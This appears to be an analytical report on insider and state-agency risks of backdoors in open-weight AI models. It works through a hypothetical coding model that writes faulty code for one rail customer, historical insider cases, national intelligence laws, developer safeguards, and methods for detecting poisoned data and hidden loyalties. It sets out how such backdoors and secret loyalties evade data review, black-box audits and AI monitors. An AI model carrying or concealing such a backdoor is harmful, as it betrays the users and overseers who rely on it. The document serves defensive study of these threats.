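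Some large datasets consist of links to files on many different websites, and some of those websites' domain names eventually expire. In a 2023 talk, the security researcher Will Pearce pointed out that anyone could buy an expired domain name and put new files at the old addresses. Developers who still trusted the dataset would then download the buyer's files, which would make the buyer one of their data suppliers.

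The commercial penalty is likely to be weaker for a vendor than for the developer. If a vendor's poisoned example led to a backdoor, customers would mostly blame the developer, whose name is on the model. The developer could drop or sue the vendor, but would first have to work out which vendor's data was responsible.

### What the record leaves out

The table compares the main cases. Times run from the first known tampering, except for XZ Utils, where they run from the release of the backdoor.

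| Case | Access | What the person changed | Time until discovery | What gave it away | What followed for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern on the project | Training code (alleged) | Up to about two months | Not publicly established | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
| xAI, May 2025 | Permission to edit the prompt, or a way round the review | Standing instructions | Hours | Odd replies to the public | Not disclosed |
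| Eddie Tipton, from 2005 | Wrote and maintained the software | A file that picks winning numbers | About nine years to identify him, ten to find the code | An unclaimed prize and a familiar voice | About five years in prison |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Trusted volunteer | A released software package | Five weeks | Slow logins | None known |
| Atlanta blockchain company, 2022 | Developer with a false identity | Two smart contracts (alleged) | Probably soon after the theft | Missing cryptocurrency | Criminal charges, still at large in June 2025 |

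Commercial stakes prevented none of these acts, but the stakes were higher in some cases than in others. ByteDance had few customers to lose over an internal research project, and XZ Utils had none. xAI, the lottery association and the blockchain company had a lot to lose, and somebody with access tampered with their products anyway. These cases show that a company's stakes don't reliably restrain its staff. They don't show that stakes have no effect, because anyone deterred by a strict review or a share option would not appear in a court file or a company statement.

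ByteDance and xAI carried on after their scandals, and the lottery association still runs Powerball. Customers might react more severely to a hidden backdoor that had harmed them, but these cases are a reason to doubt the largest estimates of what a company would lose, especially if it could convincingly blame one person.

The record is also biased towards crude acts, because those are the ones people notice. Suppose insiders committed ten crude acts and ten subtle ones, and outsiders eventually learned of nine of the crude acts but only one of the subtle ones. Crude acts would make up 90% of the public record but only half of the actual acts. The two subtle backdoors in the table came to light partly by luck. Freund found one without looking for a backdoor. Investigators found Tipton because he had bought a ticket on camera and somebody tried to collect the prize, whereas an engineer who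 planted the Halden Rail backdoor would have no prize to collect.

Delays in detection also distort the record, because some insiders' tampering may not have come to light yet. Companies have been releasing powerful open-weight models for only a few years. If someone planted a backdoor in one of them in 2024 and it took as long to surface as Tipton's scheme did, the public would learn of it in 2033.

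## State agencies inside companies, and whether the developer's country matters

Eddie Tipton worked for himself and a few friends, but an insider can also work for an intelligence service, which can pay them, do the technical work for them and wait years for a result. American courts have convicted people of secretly working for foreign states inside technology companies, and investigators have accused others. None of the known cases involves the weights of an AI model, but in some, the insiders allegedly tampered with a company's systems as well as copying its data.

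### Insiders who worked for a state

The Twitter case is among the best-proven examples of state agents inside a company. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi officials recruited two employees in the United States. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. According to US prosecutors, Alzabarah looked up private data on more than 6,000 accounts in about six months, although his job gave him no reason to. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other offences, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Alzabarah had flown to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter's managers confronted him in December 2015, so he was not tried with Abouammo.

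Saudi police had also sent Twitter formal emergency requests about at least 33 of the accounts that Alzabarah looked up. The Saudi state could therefore ask management for data, but it still recruited an engineer, presumably because Twitter might refuse or hand over less. Neither man changed how Twitter worked, however. They only needed to read data, whereas planting a backdoor requires write access.

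On 30 October 2018, the United States announced charges over a plot to steal jet engine technology, according to Fortune's *The U.S. Ratchets Up Fight Over ‘China 2025’ by Accusing Chinese Spies* (2018). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, a French aerospace manufacturer with an office in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, was developing an airliner engine with an American company while a Chinese state-owned company worked on a similar one. The department alleges that one of the insiders, an employee in the Suzhou office, went beyond reading data in January 2014 and infected one of the manufacturer's computers with malware. He had received it from his handler, an officer in the provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security.

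A month later, foreign police told the manufacturer about malware on its systems. The head of information technology and security in Suzhou, who was also working for the ministry, allegedly warned the conspirators. The same day, they arranged the deletion of an internet domain that linked the malware to them. No US court appears to have tried these accusations. If they are true, the service had recruited one person to plant the malware and another who would hear first if anybody found it. Requiring a second engineer to approve every change to its training data would do little to protect an AI developer if both engineers worked for the same service.

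The interception at Vodafone Greece is technically the closest of these cases to a backdoor in a model. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs it largely from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed rogue software on Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect phone calls. The software copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to prepaid phones. The switches already contained a wiretapping function for use with court warrants. Vodafone hadn't bought the program that manages such taps and records them for auditors, but the intruders found a way to turn on the function without it.

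The rogue software hid by removing itself from the list of running programs, and Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also falsified the switches' checksums. If somebody typed an ordinary command followed by six spaces, the switch stopped logging and accepted wiretapping commands. The scheme came to light only because an update the intruders installed in January 2005 accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson, which made the switches, investigated and found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of rogue code.

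Nobody has conclusively established whether an insider helped. Neos Kosmos reports that the Greek communications privacy authority concluded in 2006 that the participation of Vodafone insiders was "absolutely necessary" in certain phases. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of inside help and say the intruders could have worked remotely, though they think an insider would have made the early stages much easier. Few people knew how to program these switches, but they included many current and former developers at an Athens company that wrote software for Ericsson. The last person to enter the exchange before the faulty update had a visitor's badge. Investigators could not follow this up because Vodafone later destroyed the visitor books under its normal retention rules and wiped access logs during an upgrade.

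Suspicion also fell on one of Vodafone's network managers, who died the day after the company removed the software. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), newspapers linked his death to the wiretapping, but nobody had established that he was involved. The court found that Greece had not investigated the death effectively.

The state behind the operation is somewhat clearer, though no court has settled that either. Protothema's *Ex-US embassy official charged in wire-tapping scandal* reports that a Greek magistrate ordered the arrest of a former senior employee of the US embassy on espionage charges. In The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), an anonymous former US intelligence official says that the National Security Agency (NSA) installed the taps with the Greek government's approval to protect the Olympics, then secretly turned them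 back on after the Games. The official also says that about 70% of the NSA's access to foreign systems depends on human help, often from an employee whom the CIA recruits. Both agencies declined to comment.

If this account is right, any insider at Vodafone may have believed they were helping Greece catch terrorists, and may not have known that the taps were supposed to end with the Games. An AI engineer could be misled in a similar way. Somebody claiming to work for the engineer's own government might say that a few training examples would help identify criminals, when the real purpose was to leave Halden Rail's accounts open.

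Vodafone's response also fits the concern about companies making repairs quietly. Its chief executive ordered the software removed before the police were involved, which probably alerted the intruders. He told the government two days later, but the public didn't find out for almost a year. The privacy authority fined Vodafone €76m, but no court is known to have convicted anyone for installing the software.

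There is less evidence that American services place their own officers in companies. The Intercept (2014) published a draft NSA briefing from 2004 that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It lists facts about "NSA personnel (under cover)" and work with "specific commercial entities" among the agency's most closely guarded secrets. It isn't clear whether these officers held jobs at the companies or visited them under false pretences, or whether the companies were American or foreign, although the briefing mostly uses the same code letters for American ones. Schneier (2014), in *NSA Has Undercover Operatives in Foreign Companies*, also finds it hard to tell whether the officers were employees or visitors, but sees no reason to think the NSA has changed its behaviour since 2004.

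Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told The Intercept that he would be surprised if the NSA had secret agents in an American company without at least one senior executive knowing. He cited the legal and political problems this would cause. He assumed that American agencies did this in foreign companies.

### When the owners know

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, is a useful contrast because its secret owners knew about the weaknesses in its products. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company in 1970. It sold governments around the world machines whose codes the two agencies could break. The BND's ownership ended in the early 1990s and the CIA's in 2018. Journalists from The Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed the ownership in 2020.

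A few executives knew about the arrangement and most of the staff did not, so the main danger to it came from honest employees. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed an engineer who had apparently fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. For an infiltrated agent, the danger comes instead from managers, who can order an audit, withdraw the agent's access or go back to an earlier checkpoint if they become suspicious.

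The commercial argument would have failed at Crypto AG because its owners valued the intelligence more than the company's profits. In the original argument's terms, *B* was larger than *p* × *L*. Some of the loss did occur after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. Once released, he voiced his suspicions publicly, and several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts. The company still sold machines for another quarter of a century.

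### Why an agency might avoid management, and when it needn't

An agency might avoid a company's management because executives could refuse to help. Executives at a foreign developer have little to gain from helping, might fear losing customers, and might report the approach to their own government. The agency can approach an engineer instead, so deterring executives could shift some of the risk to staff without removing it.

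Going through management also means more people know about the backdoor. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of revealing it in any year. If one agent inside the company knows, the chance that the secret lasts five years is about 77% (0.95⁵). If ten people know, including executives, lawyers and engineers, the chance is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). Crypto AG shows that carefully chosen people can keep a secret much better than this, but its owners could choose the executives.

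Working through an insider also gives a state agency deniability. Executives who don't know about the backdoor can honestly deny it to customers and courts, and there is no written order to leak. If somebody finds the backdoor, the company may conclude that one of its engineers had a grudge.

A state that can compel the company has less need for an agent. Management can give the work to the right team, tell reviewers to approve it and do the same for the next model, whereas an agent may have to start again each time. At Vodafone, a routine upgrade wiped the rogue code from one switch in February 2005. Similarly, a new model trained from scratch would not contain the old model's backdoor. A state might still use an agent in a company it could command if it distrusted the executives or wanted them to be sincere when they reassured foreign customers.

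### What a state can legally demand of an employee

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep any secrets about it that they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for the help they need. (The Chinese verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require".)

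Because both articles cover citizens, an intelligence officer could approach an engineer without asking the company. The duty of secrecy might then stop the engineer from telling a manager. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work or leaks its secrets can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, takes an alarmed view of the law, arguing that it compels everybody to help and that "no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse". Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that companies that develop open-weight models remain subject to the same law, even though anyone can run the models privately.

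The best-known sceptical reading comes from lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese firm, whose opinion the Chinese telecoms company Huawei submitted to the US communications regulator in 2018. The lawyers argued that Chinese law did not authorise the state to make an equipment manufacturer plant backdoors. The text gives this view some support. Articles 7 and 14 both refer to lawful intelligence work, and Article 8 requires agencies to protect the rights of individuals and organisations. The law punishes obstruction but has no express penalty for declining to help. A general duty to cooperate also differs greatly from a specific power to make an engineer sabotage a product.

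Huawei had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some independent specialists also think the law gets too much attention, including Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs a website that translates Chinese legislation. Donald Clarke, then a professor of Chinese law at George Washington University, criticised the Zhong Lun opinion in 2019 on different grounds, arguing that the wording of the statutes settles little because Chinese law doesn't reliably constrain the government.

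Clarke's point weakens both readings, because Beijing can put pressure on an engineer without Article 7, and the engineer can't count on Article 8 for protection. The officers in the Suzhou case allegedly directed two employees more than three years before the law took effect. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". The sceptics probably have the better reading of the text, but an engineer would have more reason to worry about what an officer could do in practice than about what the law says.

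Critics of Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 warned that an agency could secretly order one programmer to alter a product without the employer's knowledge. The Act lets police and security agencies issue notices requiring technical help from a "designated communications provider", and lets the attorney-general issue notices requiring a provider to build a new capability. The definition of a provider includes a "person" who develops certain software, which in law can mean a company or an individual. Unauthorised disclosure of a notice carries up to five years in prison.

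The government replied that agencies would serve notices on companies, not their employees, and that the definition included individuals because some providers are sole traders. James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended in 2020 that Parliament amend the definition to make this clear. When the Act passed, the maximum penalty for ignoring a compulsory notice was about A$10m for a company and A$50,000 for an individual, which also suggests that Parliament mainly had companies in mind.

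The Act forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced selectively against a particular target doesn't count as systemic. The Halden Rail backdoor would be hard to classify, because every user would download the altered weights but only one customer would get the faulty code.

The nearest British powers are in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. An agency with a warrant to hack a target's equipment can serve a copy on anyone who might be able to help, but only telecommunications operators have an enforceable duty to help. The home secretary can also order an operator to maintain certain technical capabilities, and the operator can't disclose the order without permission. In both cases the legal duty falls on the operator, so its management would normally know about it. It isn't clear whether a company that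 only publishes model weights would count as an operator.

In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act comes closest to giving the government power over individuals. As Congress amended it in 2024, its definition of a communications provider included the provider's officers, employees and agents, so on paper the government could direct an employee to help it secretly collect foreigners' messages. But the power covered collecting communications, and nothing in it clearly allowed the government to have an engineer plant faulty behaviour in a product.

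The US government has also tried to make a company weaken its own product. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple opposed the order in court and in public, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. But American companies don't always resist. According to Reuters reporting cited by The Intercept, the NSA paid the security company RSA $10m to use a weak random number generator in an encryption product.

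### The case that Chinese developers carry more risk

An intelligence service faces less risk when it recruits in its own country. If a Chinese officer approaches an engineer in San Francisco, the engineer can call the FBI, but an engineer in Hangzhou has no independent authority to call. In the earlier recruitment example, the risk that somebody would report an approach roughly halved the service's chance of success, and a service working at home could largely ignore that risk.

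A state agency can also punish refusal, which should make each approach more likely to succeed. An engineer with a family and career in China might reasonably expect a refusal to affect both, whatever the statute says about penalties. If half of the people the agency approached agreed, instead of one in 20, it would have a 75% chance of at least one recruit after two approaches.

A Chinese company can do little to protect an engineer whom the state pressures to plant a backdoor. If the engineer tells a manager, the state can instruct the company to keep quiet and provide the access needed to plant it. An American developer given such an instruction could at least go to court, as Apple did, or to a newspaper. Chinese regulators may also know more about a model's defences. Remler reports that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, and require developers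 of public AI services to pass a security assessment before release. An intelligence service with that information could learn which checks a backdoor would have to get past.

This is a strong argument about the home state's power, but much of it concerns compelling companies rather than infiltrating them. That power adds to the infiltration risk only where Beijing prefers to act without the executives' knowledge.

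Beijing might also choose not to use this power. It has a commercial reason for restraint as well as the diplomatic ones mentioned earlier, since open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and business for their cloud services, as Webster notes. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, points out that no state has been publicly confirmed to have exploited a Huawei backdoor for espionage, although Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. British officials who inspected Huawei's code reported serious defects in 2019 but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. This is some evidence of restraint, but Crypto AG's customers also went decades without a confirmed case of spying through its machines.

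### The case that any state can infiltrate any laboratory

An agency most needs infiltrated agents where it can't give orders. Saudi Arabia had no authority over Twitter's executives, so it recruited their staff. By the same reasoning, China and the United States each have most reason to put agents in the other's laboratories. A backdoor in DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models could give an American intelligence agency a way into Chinese companies and ministries that use them. If somebody found the backdoor, most people outside China would probably blame the Chinese government.

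The developer's nationality may also be a poor indicator of who has access to its models. The French manufacturer's alleged insiders worked in its Suzhou office, where Chinese state security could easily reach them. An American AI developer with an office or a data contractor in China would have a similar weakness. Nationality can even help hide who controls a company. Many governments trusted Crypto AG's machines partly because the company was based in neutral Switzerland.

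Some writers who take the Chinese threat seriously accept part of this case. Fedasiuk says the difficulty of auditing AI software is "not about China, but about AI as a technology". Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, agrees that Chinese models could have backdoors but warns against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. In his main example, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the guardrails on American models got in the way. The example shows that a ban has drawbacks, but it isn't evidence of how likely a Chinese model is to have a backdoor. Sharma wants inspection to cover both open and closed models.

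The risk is not equal everywhere, even though any laboratory can be infiltrated. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a European train operator chooses between a Chinese and an American developer, counting only backdoors that would harm it. Foreign services and private grudges create the same risk at both developers, but the Chinese state adds an annual risk of 0.5% at the Chinese developer, while the American state adds 0.05% at the American one.

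| Risk from foreign services and private grudges | Chinese developer | American developer | Reduction from choosing the American developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 0.8% | 0.35% | 56% |
| 3% a year | 3.5% | 3.05% | 13% |

In both rows the Chinese developer is riskier by 0.45 percentage points. Switching to the other developer removes more than half of the operator's risk in the first row but only about an eighth in the second, where the operator would do better to ask each developer how many people can edit its weights. The dispute over country is therefore partly about how much of the total risk comes from the developer's home state.

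The answer also depends on the customer. If the rail operator carries weapons for an American ally, Beijing has an obvious motive to harm it. An Iranian operator would have good reason to reverse the home-state figures and prefer the Chinese developer. A Brazilian operator might be of little interest to either government.

### What evidence would separate the two views

Counting known agents by country wouldn't settle whether the developer's country matters. American prosecutors publish detailed charges against people who allegedly work for China or Saudi Arabia, so those cases are easy to find. China's security ministry announces some arrests of alleged foreign spies but rarely publishes evidence that outsiders can check. Much of the evidence about American operations comes from leaks, sometimes decades later. An American agent in a Chinese laboratory could remain unknown to the public for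 a long time, even if Chinese investigators had caught them.

Evidence about people who refused would be more useful. The home-state risk would look smaller if Chinese engineers had refused requests from state security and kept their jobs, and much larger if they had lost their jobs or gone to prison. Records of how often states use their powers would also help. Australia publishes yearly counts of the notices its police agencies issue under the 2018 Act, but not of those issued by its domestic intelligence agency. China publishes nothing comparable about requests under Article 14.

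Testing could help show whether the developer's country matters if researchers tested American and Chinese models the same way. Booz Allen and Hirundo tested whether Chinese models wrote worse code for American customers. The matching test would ask American models to write code for Chinese and Iranian customers. If Chinese models repeatedly wrote worse code for their government's rivals and American models didn't, deliberate state influence would become more plausible, although differences in training data could produce the same pattern. A backdoor trigger proven to target American defence contractors would make Beijing the natural suspect, but a rival intelligence service might have chosen that target to cast suspicion on Beijing.

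A developer's internal records could distinguish infiltration from compulsion. If they showed that an engineer had evaded a review and that managers had tried to find out why, infiltration would be the better explanation. If managers had waived the review, compulsion or a decision by management would be more likely. But investigators can use those records only if someone has preserved them and is willing to share them. Greek authorities questioned more than 500 witnesses over a decade, according to The Intercept, but the logs and visitor books that might have identified an insider at Vodafone were already gone.

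## Whether the developer or an outside tester would find the backdoor

An AI developer can catch an insider's backdoor before releasing a model, either by noticing the change to its data or weights or by finding the planted behaviour when it tests the finished model. Outsiders can usually only test the finished model, because few open-weight developers publish their training data.

### How controls limit one person

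The simplest control is to let fewer people change the training data. If only 20 of a developer's 100 engineers have write access, the other 80 can't poison the data without help. But somebody has to assemble the data, and the people who keep their access tend to know the system best, as Eddie Tipton did at the lottery association.

Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system for running AI models on Apple's servers, as an example of stricter limits. Staff can reach only the parts they need for their jobs, and the computing environments are short-lived, so each refresh erases any unauthorised changes. Regular refreshes suit servers that run a finished model, but a training dataset has to last for months, and any poisoned examples would remain in it throughout.

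A second control is to require another person's approval, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend for changes to datasets and data filters as well as for releases. This fails if two people collude, as the recruits in Suzhou allegedly did, but inattention is probably a more common problem. If reviewers properly read one change in five and approve the rest on trust, they will stop at most 20% of poisoned changes.

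Developers can also keep records that nobody can alter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that can't be overwritten, a log of every filter and edit, and a note of where each document came from. For text that an AI model wrote, the note should identify the model, because a model with a backdoor could pass the backdoor on to a successor trained on its output. An insider could still add poisoned examples but couldn't remove them later, which makes it easier for investigators to work out what happened.

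A developer can protect the weights by signing a checksum of each checkpoint with a private key. Anyone can then confirm that a file is the one the developer approved. The signature doesn't show that the approved file was free of backdoors, and it offers no protection against an insider who controls the key.

Signatures are also much less useful during training, when the weights change at every step. A developer could save the weights after each step, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes (at two bytes per parameter), so 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. Saving every thousandth step would need only 200 terabytes but would leave long gaps. Repeating the training to check the weights doesn't work well either, because two runs usually produce slightly different weights even without tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training runs that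 an auditor could reproduce exactly.

Staff vetting instead tries to keep hostile people away from the data. But a background check covers only a person's past, and an intelligence service may recruit an engineer years after the company hired them. The company would need to keep watching its staff, which could make honest employees feel distrusted and less willing to report attempts to recruit them.

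Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them. A developer that releases a new model every few months may be especially reluctant to make its engineers wait for approvals.

### What developers say they can withstand

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its most capable model. That month it also amended its safety policy to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats the standard is meant to stop. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

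The amended policy still promised controls against "basic" insider risk, which it defined as risk from people without access to systems that process model weights. The promised controls would therefore not have to cover an engineer who could edit a checkpoint, even if the edit took little skill.

The admission is mainly about theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the security measures are meant to stop people from illicitly obtaining the weights. But a company that couldn't promise to stop an insider from copying its weights probably couldn't promise to stop the same person from altering them. The 2025 wording may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for external review.

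The best-known benchmark for AI security also focuses on theft. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for protecting model weights. The third level is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth, top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and expressly excluded tampering.

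RAND also excluded models whose weights are already public, because there is no point in protecting a file from theft when anyone can download it. Users of these models still need to know that nobody tampered with the weights before release, and even a developer that met RAND's fifth security level would not have shown this. Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent set of security levels exists for tampering.

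*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety framework as requiring safeguards to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. This stated goal doesn't establish how well OpenAI's present controls would work.

Legal requirements add little to what is publicly known about developers' safeguards against insiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. California and New York require leading developers to describe how they manage certain risks and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to tell regulators about their insider safeguards in a confidential annex, because a public description could help a malicious employee. A company with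 excellent controls might therefore have good reason not to discuss them publicly.

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the Chinese developer no credit for disclosing how it protects Qwen3's weights from theft, including theft by insiders. Alibaba would have received credit for describing its measures or for stating that it had none. It does disclose that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of those tokens. It doesn't name the public datasets it used or explain its relationship with the people who annotated some of the data.

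DeepSeek and Moonshot have published technical reports on some of their models, but these mainly cover design, training methods and test results, not which employees can change the data. The three companies may still have controls, but on this evidence a customer like Halden Rail can't rely on those controls when choosing a model.

### Looking for the poisoned examples

Suppose an insider slips 250 of the faulty Halden Rail programs into a post-training dataset of 100,000 examples. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the dataset will see 2.5 of them on average, and has about an 8% chance of seeing none (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Reading those 1,000 examples at five minutes each would take about two weeks.

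The reviewer will therefore probably come across a poisoned example, but may not recognise it. If the reviewer notices the missing check only one time in ten, the chance of catching none of the examples rises to about 78%. Reading 10% of the dataset would bring this back down to about 8%, but only if missing the flaw in one example didn't make the reviewer more likely to miss it in the next. The poisoned programs all have the same flaw, so a reviewer who doesn't think to look for it in the first will probably miss it in the others.

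Reviewers are very unlikely to find poisoned documents by reading random samples of pre-training data. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 400 chance of including even one. To have an even chance, reviewers would need to read about 2.8 million documents, which would take 26 people a year at a minute per document. They would also have to recognise the poisoned document when they saw it.

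An AI model can read training data much faster than a person can. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, review training data designed to make a model encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit a particular politician. They gave it 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and asked it to rate how concerning they were.

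| Share of the dataset that was poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | How many of those were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These figures show how often the highest rating was right, not what share of the poisoned conversations the monitor caught. In each test, the monitor gave the highest rating to two of roughly 90 clean conversations, or about 2%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 examples in the Halden Rail dataset. If it also flagged 100 of the 250 poisoned examples, about one flag in 20 would be correct, and a small team could check every flagged example. In a billion pre-training documents, the same error rate would produce about 20 million false alarms. The error rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two mistakes per test.

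The Halden Rail examples would also be harder to flag than the ones in the experiment. An AI monitor can easily recognise that a conversation encouraging political violence is concerning, but a program with a missing check looks like ordinary bad code. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects several recent kinds of disguised poisoning. They suggest that searching for one specified behaviour, such as insecure code, may be easier than looking for anything suspicious, but they list this as an unsolved problem too.

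### Testing a model through its answers

A tester without the training data has to work from the model itself. If the weights are open, the tester can run both black-box tests, which use only the model's answers, and white-box tests, which also examine its weights and internal calculations.

Lamerton and Roger used the politician data to train a narrow secret loyalty into three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the chosen politician, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act on them. They did so in about 70% of test conversations where a user expressed such views. They almost always behaved normally when the user expressed no such views or favoured a different politician.

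They then audited the models with five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prompts that supplied the beginning of an answer. They collected 30 answers with each technique from each model at each of several levels of auditor knowledge. The detection rate was zero when the auditor knew only that models could have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, and also when the auditor knew what condition activated the loyalty. Once the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, direct questions worked best, succeeding at most 17% of the time.

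An automated auditor called Petri, which holds test conversations with a model, did no better when it wasn't given the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But an unaltered copy of the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so a tester who saw only those answers might have wrongly concluded that it had a backdoor.

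Because the samples were small, a larger audit might have found something. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%. The loyalty was also less reliable in conversations unlike its training data, which made it harder to find but would make it less useful to an attacker.

A secret loyalty may be easier to find in the training data than in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 training conversations to instil the loyalty, including examples of when not to show it. A backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after training on fewer than 900 conversations. An insider who wanted a secret loyalty might therefore have to secretly add far more data, giving colleagues many more chances to notice.

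A tester who knew what to look for would have a much better chance of finding the Halden Rail backdoor. Suppose a tester suspects that a coding model treats some customers worse, and asks it for 20 programs for each of 5,000 companies. The model omits the check by mistake in 10% of programs for most companies, but omits it in 30% of programs for Halden Rail. If the tester flags every company with at least six faulty programs, they will flag about 56 companies that the backdoor doesn't target, and they have a 58% chance of flagging Halden Rail. With another 200 programs for each flagged company, the tester could easily tell a 30% rate from a 10% rate.

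That is about 110,000 programs, which software could generate and check. But the tester had to guess that the trigger was a company name, include Halden Rail on the list and know which omission to count. Lamerton and Roger similarly argue that an auditor looking for secret loyalties could in principle try every combination of beneficiary and activating condition, but that even a moderately broad search would cost too much. Testing 1,000 beneficiaries under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations.

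Testers also do better when they can examine more than the model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions in that exercise, but methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objective. Someone testing an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data.

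### Searching the weights

The US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe spent several years developing white-box tests. Research teams submitted detection software, and a government laboratory ran it on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with backdoors. This was fairer than letting the teams examine the models themselves, because they couldn't adjust their methods to fit the answers.

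One approach looked for statistical oddities in the weights. It was quick and worked best on small models when researchers had similar clean models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Another, called trigger inversion, worked backwards to find an input that would activate the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, though it needed far more computing power. Methods that worked on image recognition often failed on language until the teams substantially adapted them.

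Detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem. A trigger could be a word, an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and Reese and colleagues conclude that there are too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible. They also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. A developer that finds a backdoor may therefore do better to return to an earlier checkpoint than to try to repair the weights.

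Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports more encouraging results for simple triggers. Its scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to create the backdoor. It extracts text the model has memorised, looks for phrases that have an unusual effect on the model's internal calculations and answers, and ranks the most likely triggers. The tester doesn't need to know what the backdoor does, and the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor.

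Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code, the closest of these tests to Halden Rail. But 13 models is a small sample, and a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. The leading open-weight models are also many times larger than any Microsoft tested.

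The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and that the scanner may miss other kinds. The Halden Rail backdoor would be difficult because each faulty program would be different. The company's name might still appear in the memorised text, which would give a tester a starting point.

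### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

A tester who can compare a model file with the original doesn't have to guess the trigger. After its Lazarus experiment, Microsoft advised organisations to compare every checkpoint with the model it was supposedly built from, before deployment and after each update. Help Net Security quotes Microsoft's Papailiopoulos as saying that AI agents can spot suspicious edits to weights, but that reliable detection requires the original. He added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

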